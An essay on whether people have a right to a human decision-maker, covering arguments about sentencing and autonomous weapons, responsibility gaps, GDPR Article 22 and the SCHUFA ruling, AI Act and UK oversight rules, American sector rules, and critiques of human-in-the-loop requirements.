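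Some versions of the argument concern the reason for a decision more than who makes it. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that predictive punishment infringes the right to be treated as an individual, so making the predictions fairer is not enough. The principle is that nobody deserves more punishment than their own wrongdoing warrants. A judge violates it by adding a year to a sentence because young men with similar records often reoffend, whether or not the judge uses a computer. The remedy would be to forbid that reason, since putting a person in charge would not prevent its use.

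### Being judged by someone who can answer for it

Tasioulas makes the better case for having a human decide, because his argument doesn't depend on people judging more accurately than machines. He supposes that an AI judge might one day write judgments as good as a human's, and asks what would still be missing.

Tasioulas first argues that litigants need an explanation, so that they know the court reached its decision for legally relevant reasons. The program Lex Machina predicts the results of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do, but it uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms, so it isn't applying the law, however accurate it is. This objection may weaken, because language models can write legal reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer. People also invent reasons after the event, so the difference between people and machines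 is smaller than Tasioulas suggests.

His second point, answerability, is harder to meet. Punishing someone treats them as a rational agent who is responsible for what they did, which is why we don't punish small children. Tasioulas suggests that full respect for an offender also requires a judge who can take responsibility for the punishment. An AI can't freely commit itself to upholding the law. The people who designed and installed it bear some responsibility, but he considers their responsibility too remote and diffuse to replace that of a judge who sentences the offender.

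He calls the third consideration solidarity. A judge who shows mercy because the offender had an abusive childhood can think "there but for the grace of God go I". A program could order the same reduction in sentence, but the order wouldn't mean the same thing because the program has never been at risk of such a life. Huq replies that mercy is a favour, so nobody can claim it as a right. That is true, but a defendant might still claim a right to a judge who is capable of mercy.

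Critics can fairly ask how many more mistakes we should accept to keep a decision maker who can answer for them. Suppose human judges would wrongly imprison 30 people in every 1,000 and a machine would wrongly imprison 10. Keeping the judges means someone can answer for each sentence, but it also sends 20 more innocent people to prison, and having a fellow human as their judge is little comfort to them. Tasioulas doesn't say how to weigh answerability against accuracy. He accepts that human judges often fall short of his description, and that their answerability could lose most of its value if their decisions were systematically wrong.

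He thinks the right would matter most where a decision has serious effects and requires balancing values about which reasonable people disagree. He doesn't ask for a human in every decision, and controlling traffic lights may be too trivial to need one. Depending on the case, the right could mean a chance to opt out, an appeal to a person or a ban on the machine. He also suggests that a society may only need to keep a sufficient number of important decisions in human hands, without having to reserve any particular one. This is easier to reconcile with Huq, since a society could keep sentencing for humans and leave housing checks to machines.

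### Whether a machine may decide to kill

The claim that only a person may decide is most common in the debate about *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Kahn (2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, takes the same view, according to Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on "killer robots"*. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, but did not commit to binding rules.

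Campaigners mix this claim with others that depend on how well the weapons work. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias among the dangers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports a Red Cross statement calling the weapons unpredictable. These may be excellent reasons for a ban now, but they would not apply to a sufficiently accurate weapon.

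Asaro's argument is meant to hold even if machines become more accurate. It holds that killing is justified only if a moral agent recognises the target as a human being and judges that there is sufficient reason to end that life. A machine can match a body to a target profile, but it can't understand what it is taking away. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) lists Asaro among several authors who oppose these weapons on grounds of dignity.

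The usual reply is that armies already kill without any such recognition. A gunner who shells a position 20 kilometres away doesn't know who is there. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones. If killing people with autonomous weapons disrespects them, so does killing them with many of the weapons soldiers already use. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that the violation would often be invisible in practice, because someone looking at the ruins of a building may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose it as a target.

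The comparison with artillery is only partly right, because the gunner, or an officer, has at least decided to attack that place at that time, and that decision can be wrong. When a weapon searches an area for hours, a person decides to launch it, but its program determines whom it kills. A landmine is a closer parallel. Most countries have banned mines that target people, though mainly because they maim civilians long after a war. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) makes a related point against the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks it is a mistake to say that such weapons "decide" anything. Even if they don't decide as people do, they change which decisions are left for people to make.

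If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same attack, a ban would protect the dignity of the targets, but more civilians would die. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons, which any case for a ban has to outweigh, though it doesn't claim that armies should use them. Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons would spare civilians in a real war. A person who would still ban them if they did must think that how people are killed can matter more than how many die. That position is coherent, and many people hold something like it about torture, but it is much more demanding than opposition to weapons that don't work properly.

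### When nobody is to blame, or the wrong person is

Even people who don't object to a machine making a decision may want someone to blame if it goes badly. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. When a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and its users may be unable to control it. Punishing the machine doesn't make sense either. So a machine can cause harm that is nobody's fault, even if a person who did the same thing would be to blame.

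Part of this gap is easy to close. A law can make a company compensate anyone its machine harms, even if nobody was careless. Blame is harder to assign, but unpredictability isn't always an excuse. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whom it would bite. Similarly, an official who installs a program knowing that one in 20 of its fraud accusations will be false is answerable for accepting that rate. But she can't explain why it flagged a particular claimant, which is the kind of answer Tasioulas wants.

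The opposite danger is that people blame whoever was nearby. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, where talk of pilot error drew attention away from how the automation had handed control to the pilots.

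A later death shows how hard it can be to divide blame. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators named this as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the driver to step in. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

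The driver was partly to blame, because she could have put the phone away. But Uber's design depended on prolonged watching, and Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people can't keep that up. If she had been watching the road and reacted too late, the case would have fitted Elish's description almost perfectly.

A nominal human decider can therefore hide a lack of accountability. If an overloaded loan officer signs a refusal without reading the file and the applicant complains, the bank can blame the officer, who can in turn blame the program. Without the signature, the applicant would at least know to complain about the people who chose the program and set the workload. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns in its title against assuming that involving a human solves this problem. Robodebt involved many human officials, yet the eventual findings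 of misconduct concerned deception about the scheme rather than decisions on individual debts.

Requiring a person to make the final decision gives the institution someone to blame. It adds accountability only if that person could have rejected the machine's recommendation, had time to judge whether to reject it, and must give reasons to someone who can check them.

### A right to the machine

People might have a right to do without human involvement if it causes avoidable deaths. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that the law should recognise a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. She says lawmakers tend to insist on a human most firmly when the stakes are highest, which is also when an inferior decision maker does the most damage. She wants them to compare people and machines on accuracy, on how easily their decisions can be explained, and on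 how easily they can improve and serve more people. She would prohibit human intervention altogether in some circumstances.

In one of Lobel's examples, which is already routine, planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. The rule requires a machine for that one task, but the pilots stay in the cockpit. Lobel also supports the California governor's 2023 veto of a bill that would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks, arguing that a driver's interventions might make the trucks less safe.

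Lobel's principle is sound, but some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She cites an official figure that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes. That figure doesn't measure how many of those crashes an automated driver would avoid, or how many new ones it would cause. She also says the evidence shows that risk scores in criminal justice reduce racial bias overall, but in the Wisconsin trial, showing judges a score made no difference to racial disparities. Lobel could reply that the judges were free to ignore the score, but then her claim is about a fully automated system, which the trial didn't test.

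Whether people should be free to refuse a more accurate machine depends largely on who bears the risk. A patient who chooses a less accurate doctor mostly endangers herself, and a hospital could respect that choice while giving other patients the AI. A motorist who insists on driving endangers everyone else on the road. In bail decisions, a defendant who chooses a human judge risks being jailed needlessly, but he may harm someone else if the judge wrongly releases him. Tasioulas's opt-out is therefore easiest to defend in medicine, where he says least about it, and harder to defend in the courts.

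### Would people accept more errors to keep a human?

In surveys, people often say they want a human, but researchers seldom ask what they would give up for one. Huq mentions a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but they may just have disliked video calls.

Tasioulas reports the psychologist Mandeep Dhami as saying that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. The observation is informal, and an offender may reasonably hope to talk a human judge into a lighter sentence, which is different from valuing the judge's humanity.

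The evidence from medicine is better. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. About 40 percent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and about 26 percent when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. In other experiments, participants paid less attention to differences in accuracy when one provider was a machine. According to Lobel, research of this kind shows that patients will forgo better care to keep a human decision maker.

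So patients can still prefer a human when they know the error rates, but that doesn't prove they value a human for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Longoni and colleagues traced patients' reluctance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. Such a patient may accept that the computer is right 85 percent of the time and still expect to be among the 15 percent it gets wrong. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

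Some people already prefer the machine, at least for small matters. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese writes that eBay customers who have used its automated dispute system are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. He expects that people may eventually demand machine decisions from governments too, especially where they would otherwise wait several years for a human one. For an applicant facing that wait, the alternative to a program's answer this week may be a few minutes of a tired official's time in three years, rather than the attentive judge whom Tasioulas describes.

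## Which decisions does the law reserve for people, and what counts as a human decision?

European law gives people a limited form of the right to a human decision that Huq rejected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets people refuse to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reproduces the article in full in its judgment in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

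An organisation may still automate such a decision completely if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards. For sensitive data such as health records, a contract isn't enough, and the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

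Article 22 therefore doesn't permanently reserve any type of decision for people. If a bank can show that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, it can use a program to refuse applicants and have an officer deal with those who object.

The word "solely" also lets companies avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, because a decision in which a person really takes part falls outside the article. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report, notes that in data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something the organisation may have to provide. Article 22 doesn't define how much the reviewer has to do, but guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

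### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice has ruled that a computed score can count as a decision, even if another company formally makes the decision. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and broadly outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

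The German court that heard her case saw that this argument would leave her unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have no duty to explain it, because the lender had made the decision, and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing a score is an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that too low a score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

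The ruling makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a human signature, but it doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's usual cut-off, and 960 of them really are bad risks. A careful officer who reads every file might refuse about 960, and an officer who follows the score without reading any files would refuse all 1,000, so both refuse almost everyone. To prove that its officers decide, a bank would therefore need evidence of how they reach their answers as well as how often they agree with the score. Even the careful officer may be drawing strongly on the score.

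A Dutch case shows what that evidence might include. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a news report from November 2026, describes four drivers who challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. It is important that Uber had to prove the human intervention was meaningful, because drivers can't see how the company reviews their cases.

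### The proposal to loosen Article 22

Article 22 still has its original wording in December 2026, but the European Commission has proposed changing it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions with a rule that allows automated decisions when certain conditions are met.

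The other change concerns the contract exception. At present, a company's claim that automation was necessary can be weakened if a person could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, summarised in the November news report, concluded that this change would have made it easier for Uber to argue in its case that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts with drivers.

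National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that they had dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated May, again described the article as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it appeared to keep the looser test of necessity, adding that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

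EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have agreed their own position, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The members were still discussing the package in mid-November.

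### Oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help make them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness and some that select or manage workers. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The company that supplies the system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

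- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system in a safe state

Nothing in this list requires a person to decide each case. A supervisor who watches a program refuse loans and can stop it might satisfy Article 14. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their freedom.

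The Act names only one cognitive bias, automation bias, and requires suppliers to help people stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article, argues that this approach does too little about the bias's causes in design and context, and that the duty is hard to enforce. A supplier that puts a warning in the manual still can't give a hospital's doctors more time to read scans. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings alone only partly reduced people's reliance on bad advice.

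The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The amended Act keeps this wording, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. "Support" might include enough time, though the text doesn't mention time. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that the system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk. An agency with a program like Michigan's MiDAS would have to stop using it, though the agency would usually be the first to judge whether there was reason to think the program posed such a risk.

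These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. For systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, people who want to challenge an automated refusal in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR.

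### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* describes the old article as a near-total ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects. Organisations may now automate most such decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

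Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This is a better test than whether a person is present, because an officer who signs whatever the program produces may not count. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics, typically in a form such as a credit score. This requirement is close to the Court of Justice's approach in the SCHUFA case, and neither settles how much reliance is too much.

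The Act also lets the government decide whether whole classes of decision count as having meaningful human involvement. In the parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a minister may declare by regulation that a described type of case does or does not meet that standard. A minister could use this power to rule out token reviews, or to approve a process in which reviewers never change a decision. These rules also apply the profiling test when a decision is reconsidered, so rerunning the same score and confirming the answer might not be enough.

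For now, organisations have to rely mostly on guidance. LOTI's report calls for human review that is timely, meaningful and competent, and "more than a token gesture". The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, published new draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

### American rules for particular decisions

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, but it has rules for particular kinds of decision. One of the best-known concerns prison sentences. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed against a six-year sentence because the judge had referred to his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis couldn't check how the program had weighed the facts about him because its maker kept the formula secret.

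The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies suggest the program may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

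Loomis and OQ both complained that a secret formula had counted against them. The European court looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score, and concluded that the score itself could be the decision. The Wisconsin court accepted the judge as the decision maker as long as he had other reasons for the sentence. That condition is easy to meet on paper, since nearly every criminal file contains something that would justify a long sentence. The judge in the case said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which may be true but which nobody could test.

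Since July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required a health insurer's medical director to individually review any refusal to pay for care that depends on medical necessity or otherwise requires medical judgement, before the refusal takes effect. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, whether a program or a junior colleague.

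Utah has allowed an AI to renew some prescriptions without a clinician. The state announced the pilot, run with the company Doctronic, in January 2026. It covers patients with chronic conditions and only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, and it excludes controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI acted alone, and the AI passes doubtful cases to a doctor.

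Those 250 reviews do test the machine, but the sample is small. Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). On 100,000 renewals, that would mean up to about 1,200 mistakes. Most might be harmless. Doctors who renew prescriptions in a hurry also make mistakes, so the state would need to know those doctors' error rate to tell whether the pilot made patients safer.

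The laws in Arizona and Utah are consistent in letting AI approve requests but involving a person when approval is in doubt. Arizona requires a doctor's involvement before an insurer refuses care, while Utah lets AI renew prescriptions and refer doubtful cases. New Zealand's accident insurer divided its claims on the same principle, though wrongly renewing a medicine can hurt a patient in a way that wrongly accepting an insurance claim can't.

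The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise the necessary judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the time before launch. That would not satisfy Asaro, who wants a person to judge each killing. Most weapons that select and attack targets on their own must also pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use, and must undergo realistic testing.

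### A reviewer with 400 denials a day

These rules use four main tests of a human decision: whether the person can change the result, is competent to judge it, has enough time, and can see the evidence.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with its guidelines | Can change the decision | Required | No minimum | All relevant data |
| AI Act | Can override or stop the system | Competence and training | "Support", but no minimum | Can interpret the output |
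| UK Act | Implied by "meaningful" | Not spelled out | No minimum | Not spelled out |
| *Loomis* | Judge keeps full authority | A judge | No minimum | Other reasons needed; formula stays secret |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Independent judgement | Medical director | Individual review, but no minimum | Not only a recommendation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Can exercise judgement over force | Trained operators | No minimum | Clear information about the weapon's status |

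None of them sets a minimum time for each case, and without enough time the other three do little good. Suppose an insurer's program recommends denials, and an experienced doctor approves 400 of them in an eight-hour day. She can open the patient's records and reverse any denial, but she has only 72 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can read 48 a day, or 12 percent. If 5 percent of the recommended denials are wrong, that makes 20 a day. She will come across two or three of them in the files she reads, and will probably approve the other 17 or 18.

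Under the GDPR, the insurer would struggle to show that she made these decisions. If the decisions counted as automated, the insurer couldn't justify them by its contract with the patient alone, because they use health data. It would need explicit consent or a suitable law. In Britain the same facts would suggest that her involvement wasn't meaningful, and the tighter limits on sensitive data would apply. The AI Act might not help the patient even after December 2027, because its list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance but doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's decisions on claims.

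In Arizona, an insurer with this workload would probably break the law if it denied claims on grounds of medical necessity, because 72 seconds leaves little time for independent judgement. That might be long enough to confirm that a claim is a duplicate, but the Arizona rule doesn't cover such denials. The insurer could pass a test like the one in *Loomis*, because each letter would state a medical reason that supports the denial, and no one could tell from the letter whether the doctor had thought of that reason or merely accepted it.

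A patient who receives one denial can't see that the doctor signed 399 others that day. A regulator would need the insurer's records of how long she had each file open, whether she looked at the medical notes and how often she overruled the program. These records could mislead, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. Testing doctors with planted files that contain obvious errors would give better evidence, but none of these rules requires it.

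### What is the person there for?

An insurer might keep this doctor for reasons other than catching mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles a person can play in an automated system. The examples in the table apply them to insurance claims.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | A doctor reads the records and reverses bad denials |
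| Resilience | Step in when the system fails | Staff stop the program and process claims by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | A doctor explains why the treatment isn't necessary |
| Dignitary | Respect the person affected | Someone listens to the patient before deciding |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A named doctor signs the denial |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone took care | A patients' representative sits on the review panel |
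| Friction | Slow the system down | The insurer can deny only as many claims as doctors can review |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | The doctor stays employed |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A call handler explains how to appeal |

These roles need different people and conditions. To correct errors, the doctor needs time, the records and better judgement than the program on at least some cases. To respect the patient, she may need to talk to him, even if she is no more accurate than the program. To slow the insurer down, she needs only ordinary medical skill, but she must refuse to hurry. With 400 files a day, she can take the blame and keep her job, but she can do little else on the list.

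Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often add a person without choosing among these roles. They call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker falls into it by adding a person to supply the judgement and mercy a program lacks, and expecting the combination to have the strengths of both. It may instead have the weaknesses of both, with a person who is too slow to keep up with the program and too rushed to use judgement.

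The three authors take no common position on which decisions to automate. Price expects medical AI to do enormous good and doubts that doctors will often improve on it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make disastrous mistakes. But they agree that the law should regulate the person and the machine as one system. They take as models the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, which cover the design of the technology, the people who operate it and the organisation around them. They treat the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act at least makes the organisation using the system responsible for its overseers' training and support, though it doesn't say which of the nine roles those overseers are meant to perform.

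Official guidance has begun to reflect this criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites the MABA-MABA trap and rejects several other common assumptions, such as that a system will hand difficult cases to a person or that a supervisor has the authority to object. It gives the example of England's 2020 grades, where an external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the guidance recommends a "presumption of automation", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and build in safeguards to match.

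This is sensible as a precaution, but the document explicitly offers no legal interpretation, so it doesn't change what Article 22 means. The presumption also takes little evidence to trigger. One of the document's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed the tool, and the document presents this as a classic case of automation bias, though frequent agreement alone doesn't show that.

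The EDPS guidance defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This is much more demanding than the legal tests, which concern what the reviewer is able to do. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had authority, legal training and more evidence than the algorithm, yet their overrides raised the rate of misconduct. A court applying the legal tests would probably call their decisions human, even though their oversight wasn't meaningful by the EDPS definition.

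A legislator could reasonably want either standard. If people have a right to answerable judges, as Tasioulas argues, the legal tests are the relevant ones, even when the judge makes mistakes. If the purpose is to protect defendants and the public from a bad algorithm, authority and training matter only if they improve decisions. A law that requires "meaningful" review without stating its purpose leaves courts to guess which standard applies.

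### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that most such policies fail at their main purpose because they assume abilities people lack. Green examined 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human input. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them.

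Green first objects that the great majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. The experiments on automation bias support this, but the field evidence is more mixed. Hotline staff in Allegheny County often resisted scores that a technical fault had distorted, and about one bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm. People can sometimes supervise an algorithm, but lawmakers can't assume that any particular group of officials will.

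The second objection is that oversight rules make faulty algorithms easier to adopt. Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a fraud detector that wrongly accuses one person in four. The agency probably couldn't justify the purchase if the program decided cases alone. If a caseworker must approve each accusation, the agency can say the program only gives advice, and the seller can blame the caseworker for the mistakes. Green concludes that oversight rules give the public a false sense of security and shift responsibility from the people who chose the program to junior staff. Dutch officials reviewed every claim that the childcare benefits model selected, but this did not prevent the scandal.

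Green proposes letting agencies use algorithms and human oversight only if they justify both beforehand. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If the algorithm violates basic rights, is untrustworthy or doesn't fit the task, the agency could not use it, even with human review. The agency would also need evidence that its form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves its staff's decisions. It would then publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

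The agency could test human review of the fraud detector by giving caseworkers 200 old accusations that investigators had already checked, including 50 found to be false. If the caseworkers stopped 45 of the false ones and let nearly all the true ones through, the agency would have evidence that the arrangement works. If they stopped only five, the agency would learn, before anyone lost their benefits, that the caseworkers miss most false accusations. The test should use the real workload, because caseworkers who have an hour for each file may do far better than those who have two minutes.

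Parts of this procedure already exist. The Defense Department reviews and tests autonomous weapons before using them, though senior officials approve them, not the public. Utah had doctors check the first renewals, which tests the AI but not the doctors who later receive the cases it is unsure about. Neither test compares the new arrangement with how well people did the job before.

That comparison is also the weak point in Green's proposal. An agency must prove that an algorithm helps before adopting it, but it needs no proof to leave decisions with unaided staff, even if they decide badly. When staff are slow or biased, each month of review prolongs the harm. Requiring public approval could also block a good algorithm. In Flint, pressure from residents was part of the reason the city dropped an accurate model. A legislator could fix the first problem by requiring the agency to publish its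 staff's error rate alongside the algorithm's. The second is harder to fix without taking away the public's power to reject bad algorithms.
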